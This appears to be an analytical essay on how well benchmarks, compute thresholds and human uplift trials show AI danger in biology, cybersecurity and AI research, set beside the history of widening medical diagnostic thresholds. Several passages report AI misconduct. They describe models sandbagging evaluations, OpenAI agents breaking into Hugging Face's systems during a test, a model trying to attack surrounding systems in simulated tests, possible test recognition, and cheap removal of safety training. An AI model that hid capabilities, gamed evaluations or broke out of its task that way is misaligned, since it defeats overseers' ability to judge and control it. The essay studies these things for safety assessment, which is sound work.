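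Compute has practical advantages as a proxy. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and the figure does not depend on the testers' skill or on whether the model deliberately underperforms. It also predicts ability fairly well when differences in compute are large, because models trained with a hundred times more compute generally do better at almost everything.

Compute is much less useful for comparing models of similar size. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call it a coarse measure whose link to capability changes as algorithms improve. For illustration, if better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations at first would take only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, so a model could have it and stay well below the EU's threshold. Distillation can also give a small model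 some of a large one's abilities with little compute.

Training compute also doesn't reflect changes made to a model after training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. This made the model much easier to misuse but hardly changed its training compute.

They recommend that models above the compute threshold get closer attention, but that models below it not be exempt from regulation. Used this way, the 10^25 threshold resembles the age at which a health service invites people for screening, which determines who gets a test but is not a diagnosis. The law is harder to justify if regulators treat models below the threshold as safe.

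### Biology: knowledge tests and agent tasks

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Its questions, many with images, are about practical problems in virology labs. Each comes with a list of statements, and the model must pick all the correct ones. Human experts answered questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues.

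*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the experts scored 22.1% and the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. o3 beat 94% of the virologists. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company now publishes the score only to show the trend, since every model it tests beats the experts.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can do a job from start to finish. Agent tasks come closer to testing that, and the results are mixed. *ABC-Bench* (2026) contains tasks that require both biology and programming, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. The paper also reports one check in a real laboratory, in which an OpenAI model wrote and executed instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot joined pieces of DNA.

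Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. It is separate from LAB-Bench, an older knowledge test. The agent receives everything the laboratory knew at some point in a project and must choose the next step. Graders compare its choice with what the scientists decided, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the weakest of the five agents met 18.4%.

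The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so a knowledge test would have overestimated their unaided performance. The grading may be a little harsh, because a choice that differed from the laboratory's could also have been reasonable.

Developers are also trying tests closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. The model cannot have memorised unpublished results, and the right answer comes from an actual experiment. But predicting the outcome of ordinary research is still a different task from helping somebody make a weapon.

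### Biology: trials with people

An uplift trial compares people with and without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every trial also measure the AI working alone. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether people improve the model's answer, pass it on unchanged, or make it worse.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison for most of its tasks. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and they worked on problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and computer tasks. Ten of them had no science background and alternated between using several AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13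 hours for some tasks.

The headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer and exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22%.

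In one task set, a long virology exercise, novices with AI did no better than those without it (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed much of the advantage of having a model, because participants had to understand the paper rather than find it. This explanation is uncertain, because some models also refused to help and participants did not receive part of the instructions.

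All of this work was done on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work, which took place between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Earlier hands-on trials were rare, short or limited to about ten people.

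The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in, and the researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome in advance.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Comparison |
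|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

AI therefore had no detectable effect on the main outcome, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The estimate for a typical task comes from an analysis the researchers added after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

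With so few successes, the trial could detect only a large effect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial of this size would almost certainly detect a fivefold uplift but would more likely than not miss a doubling. The upper limit of 2.62 is just below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had decided to accept in its trial of Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's figure applied to written plans, and nobody has shown that an uplift in planning corresponds to the same uplift in the laboratory.

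The two trials used several of the same models, or models from the same few months, so comparing them is a rough test of whether uplift on a computer predicts uplift in the laboratory. Accuracy more than tripled on the computer tasks, but success in the laboratory hardly changed. The trials had different tasks and participants, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence against using the computer tasks as a proxy for laboratory performance.

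Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results in advance. According to METR (2026), whose staff member helped to run the trial, the results surprised most domain experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. Before the trial, anyone who inferred danger directly from high test scores was probably overestimating how much the models could help a novice.

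### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and that a chatbot cannot easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

But many of them had received bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as asking for the correct materials, but many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

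This makes the laboratory work look easier. Twelve successes among 56 people is 21%, but 12 among 29 is 41%. If everyone who asked for materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the higher rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who made the right choice may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how far ahead of the internet group they would have been.

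Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, because a computational error was stopping people before they started lab work. It is still unknown whether the benefit would extend to a whole project, because each later stage can fail in different ways.

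Researchers also disagree about how much protection the lack of practical skill ever provided. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so security experts rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, which supports the opposing view.

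Novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Testing teams of experts would be harder. According to METR, experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer supervision. A null result among undergraduates is therefore weak evidence about the threshold for novel weapons, which concerns well-funded teams.

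### The zone of ambiguity

These results put a developer in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity." Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not establish that the risk is high either.

Evidence that rules out danger needs different properties from evidence that establishes it. Some kinds of dangerous help require knowledge of virology, but that knowledge is not enough on its own. A model that lacks it cannot give the help, so a clear failure on a good test is strong evidence of safety. A model that passes may still lack something else the help requires.

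We can quantify this with the formula for the proportion of positive results that are correct, counting a pass as a positive result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, and 99% of dangerous models pass. While models are still weak, perhaps only 10% of safe ones pass, so a pass raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 71%. A few years later, 95% of safe models pass too, because they all know a lot of virology. A pass then raises the chance from 20% to only 21%. A failure would lower it to about 5%, but hardly any new models fail.

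When it tested Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic reported best scores of 89% and 91% for its ASL-3 models on two long virus tasks it had also used for Opus 4. Both scores were above the 80% cut-off. Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline on all four of the LAB-Bench tests Anthropic used. None of these results could offer reassurance, and Anthropic had no newer trial with volunteers to measure how much the model helped people in practice.

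Longer trials ought to resolve the ambiguity, but newer models come out before the results do. METR counted four new frontier models released while the eight-week laboratory trial was running. A team of four had spent more than a year preparing the trial, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By November 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues had already shown that newer models avoided some of the errors that had held participants back. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, most of which nobody would now choose to use.

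Cost is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year on several models at once, and using the results to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. A developer could then tighten its safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. This would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can no longer change the safeguards.

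Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further and predicting uplift from test scores, with an equation of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

in which U is the uplift, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and researchers estimate each β from past uplift trials. Developers would run a new trial only when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. The idea resembles the way medical researchers check a surrogate across many trials, and at present there are far too few trials to do it. Anthropic's February report gives an uplift for only three models: Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose figure was 1.53. With only three results, an equation with three coefficients would fit them perfectly and tell us nothing about the next model.

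Even those three results raise doubt about the virology test as a proxy. According to a note in the same report, Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on the test than Opus 4, although people wrote much better plans with Opus 4. The groups were small and the difference in test scores may be trivial, but a proxy should at least rank models correctly.

Vaccaro and colleagues would also let researchers substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. The German standard for a highly reliable medical surrogate is a correlation of at least 0.85, or an R² of about 0.72. The two figures measure somewhat different relationships, and a low threshold may be sensible in a new field. However, a proxy with an R² just above 0.25 would leave most of the variation unexplained.

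### Absence of evidence in small trials

Small trials can make the ambiguity worse if developers treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used the company's new model, Beam, and others a competitor's, Kimi K3. Graders scored the plans on 14 points that a workable plan would need to cover.

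Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, that the result was not statistically significant, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model gives material help to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it was designed to compare two AI models with each other. Even a perfect tie could mean that both models were harmless or that both were very helpful.

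The appropriate method is an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this for any claim of safety, with enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern. By this standard, the 2025 laboratory trial would support a claim that mid-2025 models less than tripled novices' chance of completing the core tasks, but not that they less than doubled it.

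In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) offers readers a simpler check: ask what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Reflection measured the difference between two sets of written plans, but its claim is about what novices could do with a weapon.

### Cybersecurity: from a perfect score to working attacks

OpenAI's evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical also began with a test that had stopped being useful. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could have understated its ability, because the test couldn't measure anything higher, or overstated it, if the answers had leaked.

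The fresh set of 20 flaws addressed the possible leak and, to some extent, the ceiling. The strongest evidence against memorisation was that Astra used two previously unknown flaws, which the test did not require. Nobody had published them, so Astra could not have remembered them. OpenAI also found that Astra needed far fewer words of output than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes each attempt cheaper for an attacker.

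A benchmark gives the model a flaw or a program to work on and a definition of success. In the expert-led sessions, Astra had to find the flaws itself and combine them. Its browser attack worked as soon as the browser opened a file.

Testing whether a model can attack real software comes much closer to the feared harm than any biology test does, mainly because a successful test produces a working attack. An attack that works on a real browser in a laboratory will usually work on other computers running the same version. It requires nothing like the bench work at which most of the novices failed, and the testers know within minutes whether it has succeeded.

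The break-in at Hugging Face is another reason to think that cyber tests track real harm. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they broke into the company's computers, using the skills the test was measuring. Researchers can compare cyber test scores with real outcomes, including this incident and recorded criminal use of AI models, but they have almost no such outcomes for biology.

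Even here, a gap remains between test results and real harm. To cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition, an attacker would have to reach many important systems before their owners noticed and installed a fix. Companies watch their networks and keep backups, and the software in a power station differs from a web browser. The published tests did not include active defenders. OpenAI also tested Astra with the advanced access it gives approved users, so the scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the released model.

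The tests of Astra also don't show how much a model helps people with little skill. To study this, the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial split 157 participants of differing skill equally between groups with and without AI, and gave them challenges such as finding and exploiting flaws. The question matters less for a model that can carry out an attack by itself, because its user needs to supply little more than a target.

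### AI research: a right answer from weak evidence

Tests of a model's ability to do AI research, like the biology tests, have become too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. It solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems, but programming is just part of a researcher's job.

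Since the tests no longer ruled the capability out, Anthropic relied more on the opinions of its staff. It asked 16 of them whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, had more than an even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague task by itself for a week and lacked judgement about priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

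Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey used as evidence was small, its questions were too coarse and its framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

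METR's other main criticism is about the proxy. Anthropic's survey asked whether the model could replace researchers completely, but a model could speed up AI research a great deal without replacing anybody. The number of yes answers might therefore stay at zero while the danger grew.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because of what it learned after the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. In medicine, this would be like a doctor looking at the wrong scan and correctly telling a patient that a lump is harmless. The correct answer would give the next patient no reason to trust the doctor's method.

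A developer can observe much of the outcome in AI research, unlike in biology. If models are accelerating its research, it should see faster progress. Anthropic tracks this, and in February its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been steady for about a year. Measuring past progress can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. METR recommended adding measures that would give earlier warning, as well as larger and more detailed surveys.

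### When a low score is misleading

A false negative can occur when the people using a model don't elicit its full ability. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem.

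The low uplift in these trials is realistic if real attackers are as clumsy as the participants. But attackers could be more motivated than paid volunteers and spend months learning how to use a model. After its release, other people may also build tools for it that the testers did not have. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Until this is known, a developer that wants to rule out danger should use the higher of two figures, the one for the model alone and the one for the model with a user.

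Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability during an evaluation, hiding a dangerous capability until after release. A model that recognises a test could do this selectively, and could also behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulated environment with tempting targets to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better behaved. That is the most natural reading, but the score alone can't rule out that Astra held back because it could tell it was in a simulation.

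Weak prompting, sandbagging and test recognition all make a model look less dangerous than it is, so they mainly make it harder to rule danger out. Evidence that a model is dangerous is much harder to produce by accident, provided the answers have not leaked. Astra could not have faked a working attack when it took control of a hardened computer, whether or not it had recognized the test. A developer can accept such a result at face value, but before accepting a low score it needs separate evidence that the model used its full ability and that the testers knew how to use the model.

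## How diagnostic thresholds have moved in medicine

Even when a measurement is accurate, someone has to choose the cut-off, and later committees can move it. *Incremental benefits and harms* (Bell, Doust and Glasziou, 2018) describes how medical specialties widen disease definitions more often than they narrow them. Some of these changes have probably saved lives, while others have turned healthy people into patients with little evidence that they would benefit.

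### Why a small shift adds so many people

Most people's blood pressure is near the average, and very high readings are rare. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Thresholds*, report that the upper number, the systolic pressure, averaged 123.3 among US adults aged 30 to 79, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.9. If the readings follow a bell curve, the share of people above a cut-off c is

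1 − Φ((c − 123.3) ÷ 16.9),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from the average. The table applies this formula to 1,000 adults.

| Cut-off | Adults above it | Adults added by lowering the cut-off 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 15 | – |
| 150 | 57 | 42 |
| 140 | 162 | 105 |
| 130 | 346 | 184 |
| 120 | 577 | 231 |

Each step down adds more people than the one before, because the cut-off moves towards the middle of the curve, where readings are more common. Lowering the cut-off from 140 to 130 more than doubles the number of patients. The figures are approximate, since real readings don't follow a bell curve exactly and doctors also look at the lower number, the diastolic pressure.

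The added patients have the mildest abnormalities, so they usually have less to gain from treatment. Doctors express the gain as the number needed to treat (NNT), which is how many people they must treat for one of them to avoid a bad outcome:

NNT = 1 ÷ (risk without treatment × relative reduction in risk).

*Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) reports the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease among Americans not yet taking blood-pressure drugs. The average risk was 9.2% for those who qualified for the drugs under both the 2017 and the 2025 US guidelines, and 2.4% for those who might newly qualify in 2025. If treatment cuts the risk by 20%, the reduction in major cardiovascular events that the American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2025) gives for each 10-point fall in systolic pressure, the number needed to treat (NNT) is 54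 in the first group and 208 in the second.

*Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis* (Bandovas, Leal and colleagues, 2022) points out that the benefit of a treatment shrinks as patients' risk falls, while the chance of harm stays roughly constant. If one patient in 100 has a serious side effect over the ten years (an invented figure), treatment causes about one side effect for every two events it prevents in the higher-risk group, and about two for every event it prevents in the lower-risk group.

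Early treatment looks better over a longer period. Sayed and colleagues estimate the average 30-year risk at 28.8% in the first group and 14.4% in the second, partly because the second group is younger. With the same 20% reduction, the NNTs are 17 and 35, so the ratio between the groups falls from nearly four to two. This is a good argument for treating some people early, but it assumes that they take the drugs for decades and that the benefit lasts.

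Blood pressure is also only one part of a person's risk. People who might newly qualify for treatment in 2025 had a lower average risk than those who would not qualify under either guideline (2.4% compared with 3.4%). Some people in the latter group had diabetes or heart disease despite normal blood pressure.

Committees sometimes defend a looser cut-off by pointing out that most of the harm happens to people who don't meet the old one. The National Osteoporosis Foundation argued this way in 2003, when it recommended treating women with a bone-density score below −2.0 instead of −2.5. (A score of 0 is the average for white women in their twenties.) Most hip fractures occurred in women who scored above −2.5, but only because there were so many more of them. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had made a similar observation about disease in general decades earlier. Bandovas and colleagues explain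 that he concluded health services should try to lower the average risk of the whole population, and that he did not argue for diagnosing more people.

### Four changes in the 1990s

In 1999, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth Medical School used a national health survey to calculate how many Americans would become patients under new definitions of four common conditions. Meetings & Conventions' *HEALTH BEAT* (1999) summarised their results. *Changing The Rules*, an excerpt from a book they later wrote with their colleague Gilbert Welch, gives the cut-offs for three of the four conditions.

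| Condition | Change | People added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Fasting blood sugar from 140 to 126 mg/dl | 1.7 million | 14% |
| High blood pressure | Level for drug treatment from 160/100 to 140/90 | 13.5 million | 35% |
| High cholesterol | Total cholesterol from 240 to 200 mg/dl | 42.6 million | 86% |
| Overweight | A lower ratio of weight to height | 29.5 million | 42% |

Many people had more than one of these conditions. The share of adults with at least one rose from 58% to 75%.

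The new cholesterol cut-off added the most people because it was close to the national average. The increase for diabetes looks modest because most people with the disease already had a diagnosis. Among Americans aged 40 to 74 without a diagnosis, 2.2 million had blood sugar above the old cut-off and another 1.9 million were between the new and old cut-offs, according to *New Diabetes Guidelines*. A doctor who screened this group would therefore find nearly twice as many new cases with the new cut-off as with the old one.

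A large randomised trial in people whose cholesterol had previously counted as normal supported the cholesterol change. Over five years, about 5% of untreated patients and 3% of treated patients had a first major heart problem, so the NNT was 50. Welch and colleagues extended these results to 24 years, the remaining life expectancy of a typical participant. Of 100 people treated, they estimated that 8 would avoid a heart problem, 14 would have one despite treatment, and 78 would never have had one even without treatment.

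That calculation assumes a constant yearly risk. Heart attacks become more common with age, so the true number who would never have had a problem is probably below 78, but it would still be a large share of the patients.

A wider definition of a disease can also make treatment look more successful than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients develop complications, and doctors then add 100 patients with milder cases, 4 of whom develop complications. The complication rate falls from 20% to 12% without anyone's health improving. Bandovas and colleagues warn that people may mistake this kind of change for progress.

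### Blood pressure: from 140 to 130

In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cut-off for hypertension (high blood pressure) from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of US adults classified as having hypertension from about 32% to about 46%. The increase was smaller than in the bell-curve example, mainly because people already taking blood-pressure drugs counted as patients under both definitions. Among people aged 45 to 75, the new cut-off would increase the number classified as having hypertension by 27% in the United States and 45% in China, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

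The societies advised most of the new patients to change their diet and habits rather than take drugs. The share of adults for whom they recommended drugs rose by only about two percentage points.

The main new evidence came from SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 Americans aged 50 or over. All had a systolic pressure of at least 130 and an increased risk of cardiovascular disease, and none had diabetes. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in half of them and below 140 in the rest. The researchers ended the treatment comparison early, after a median of 3.3 years, because the lower target was clearly better.

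By then, 5.2% of patients in the intensive group had suffered a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a similar event, compared with 6.8% in the standard group. In the intensive group, 3.3% had died from any cause, compared with 4.5% in the standard group. The intensive target therefore prevented one major event for every 61 patients and one death for every 90. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that patients aged 75 or over benefited even more, and that the lower target also reduced mild cognitive impairment.

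The lower target also carried risks. Serious adverse events that the researchers considered at least possibly related to the treatment affected 4.7% of the intensive group and 2.5% of the standard group, a difference of one patient in 46. Low blood pressure, fainting and kidney injury were more common in the intensive group. Many patients would accept these risks for a lower chance of dying.

SPRINT is strong evidence for a lower treatment target in people like its participants, whose average age was 68 and most of whom had at least a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. It is weaker evidence for a new definition of hypertension, because more than 90% of the participants were already taking blood-pressure drugs, so the trial mostly tested how far doctors should lower the blood pressure of existing patients.

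Joule, a Canadian service for doctors, also criticises the societies for relying largely on one trial, SPRINT, which did not measure blood pressure in the typical way. Its patients rested quietly for five minutes before an automated device took three readings. A hurried reading in an ordinary clinic may be higher, so a cut-off of 130 could include people who would have measured below 130 in the trial.

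In Healthed's *New blood pressure guidelines may make millions anxious*, Bell and colleagues estimate that 9% of people newly diagnosed under the 2017 definition might benefit because they are at high risk or already have heart disease. For another 11%, the benefits and harms are roughly balanced. The remaining 80% are at low risk and, in the researchers' view, will not benefit.

Earlier evidence on low-risk patients supports their concern. Lin (2018), in *For mild hypertension in low-risk adults, harms of drug therapy outweigh benefits*, cites a review of trials in people with blood pressure readings of 140–159/90–99, which found that drugs did not reduce strokes, other cardiovascular events or deaths compared with a placebo. The review could have missed a small benefit because so few low-risk people have a stroke during a trial, but doctors would have to weigh a benefit that small against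 the side effects.

Supporters of the change look at its effect on the whole population. Science News' *Keeping people within U.S. blood pressure guidelines saves lives* reports an estimate that following the 2017 guideline could prevent hundreds of thousands of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The estimate is compatible with Bell and colleagues' figures if most of the gain comes from better treatment of high-risk patients. Good evidence supported the lower cut-off for those patients, but most of the newly diagnosed were at low risk, and for them it was threshold creep.

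For people at low risk, the definition of hypertension widened before the recommendation for drugs did. In 1997, a US committee classed a blood pressure of 135/85 in a healthy 45-year-old as "high-normal". Its successor called the same reading "prehypertension" in 2003. The 2017 guideline called it hypertension but recommended no drugs for someone at low risk. Since 2025, the ACC and its partners have recommended drugs if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail to bring the reading below 130/80.

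Sayed and colleagues estimate that this last step could make 19 million more Americans eligible for drugs. Metlock and colleagues found a net increase of only about 420,000 from the same guideline, because they did not count low-risk people who would first try to change their habits. The effect depends on how many of those people succeed and how many doctors follow the advice. The ACC plausibly argues that high blood pressure early in life increases the risk of heart disease later, but SPRINT did not include anyone under 50.

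### Prediabetes and other early labels

A committee can also create a new category just below a disease without changing the definition of the disease itself. The American Diabetes Association introduced the term "prediabetes" in 2002 for people whose blood sugar is above normal but too low for a diagnosis of diabetes. Welch and colleagues report that the category covered 57 million Americans. In 2010, the association used lower cut-offs for fasting blood sugar or glycated haemoglobin, the longer-term measure of blood sugar used in the ACCORD trial. Bandovas and colleagues report that this raised the share of people with prediabetes from 26% to 31% in the United States and from 26% to 50% in China.

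The prediabetes label is meant to help people avoid diabetes. But Bandovas and colleagues cite studies in which more than half of people with prediabetes never developed diabetes, and trials in which even highly personalised risk information did not change people's behaviour. A label that doesn't change behaviour can still lead to anxiety, more appointments and drugs.

Trials of treatments for such conditions can mislead if researchers count a later diagnosis as the bad outcome. In a trial of candesartan, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in people with prehypertension, 14% of the treated group and 40% of the placebo group had developed hypertension after two years. Welch and colleagues observe that such a drug was bound to produce this difference. After everyone had spent two more years on a placebo, the figures were 53% and 63%, which suggests a small lasting effect. Like other trials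 that rely on a surrogate endpoint, the trial did not establish whether early treatment prevented heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

### The panels that set the definitions

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) provides the most systematic evidence on how definitions change. The researchers used the most expensive diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States to identify 14 common conditions. For each condition, they looked for the most recent decision on its definition by a major US-based panel between 2000 and April 2013, and found 16 publications by 15 panels. All six researchers then judged whether each publication would increase or reduce the number of people diagnosed.

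Ten publications widened a definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels created categories for early stages of disease, such as prehypertension and preclinical Alzheimer's disease. Others lowered a threshold, for example by allowing a diagnosis of depression in people who had recently been bereaved. Others adopted tests that could find disease earlier, including for multiple sclerosis and heart attacks. The unclear cases included a new method for diagnosing chronic lung disease, which the panel thought might find more disease in older people and less in adults under 45.

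The panels gave reasons for widening definitions, including new evidence of risk and a need for consistent criteria in research, but they paid much less attention to harm. Six of the 15 mentioned a possible harm, mostly in passing, and none assessed the harms rigorously. Only one publication mentioned overdiagnosis. In 1999, Schwartz and Woloshin called it an open question whether new patients would suffer important harm. Moynihan and colleagues found the question still largely unanswered 14 years later.

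Fourteen panels disclosed their members' financial interests. On average, 75% of members had ties to drug or device companies, usually through consulting, speaking fees or research funding. Members with ties had them to a median of seven companies, and people with ties led 12 of the panels. The companies with the most ties usually sold or were developing drugs for the condition under discussion. On the panel that created prehypertension, nine of the 11 members had ties, and three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to eight members.

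These figures do not prove that money caused the changes. The study is cross-sectional, so it describes the panels at one point in time and does not show what happens when their ties change. It also has no comparison group of panels without ties. Senior specialists often work with industry, so a panel of leading experts might have many ties whatever it decides. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the study covers conditions with high spending or large drug markets, where companies have the most reason to recruit experts.

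Among the 13 panels for which the paper gives a clear figure, the average share of members with ties was about 72% on panels that widened a definition and 73% on those that did not. One panel is in both groups because it made decisions about two conditions. This rough comparison covers too few panels to rule out an effect, but the study contains no sign that panels with more ties were more likely to widen definitions.

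Panels with industry ties do not always widen disease definitions. The clearest counterexample is the one panel that narrowed a definition, by raising the threshold for anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. Of its 17 members, 15 had industry ties, including 13 with ties to Amgen, which sells a drug for the condition. Moynihan and colleagues also cite research on advisers to US drug regulators that found no significant correlation between the advisers' financial conflicts and how their committees voted.

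The ties are still concerning. Sincere panel members can still give too much weight to benefits their sponsors emphasise. Ties could also affect what a panel investigates, including whether it looks at harm at all, and a study of final decisions would not detect this.

### Other reasons for wider definitions

Specialists spend their careers treating the worst cases of a disease. Welch and colleagues think this leads specialists to concentrate on finding everyone who might benefit and to overlook those who won't. Paul Glasziou, one of the researchers on the 2013 study, notes in InSight+'s *diagnosis creep the new problem in medicine* that the panels that define diabetes consist largely of diabetes specialists. A family doctor, who sees many more people with mild abnormalities, might choose a different cut-off.

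Doctors also have more reason to fear missing a case than treating someone unnecessarily. A patient may sue over a missed cancer, while an overdiagnosed patient usually feels grateful. Bandovas and colleagues report that doctors most often give fear of malpractice claims as the reason for unnecessary tests and treatment.

Treating mild disease can also cause harm. Welch prescribed a drug for a 74-year-old man after a routine test found mild diabetes. Six months later, the man's blood sugar fell so low that he blacked out while driving and broke his neck. He recovered, never resumed treatment, and had no complications of diabetes by the age of 90.

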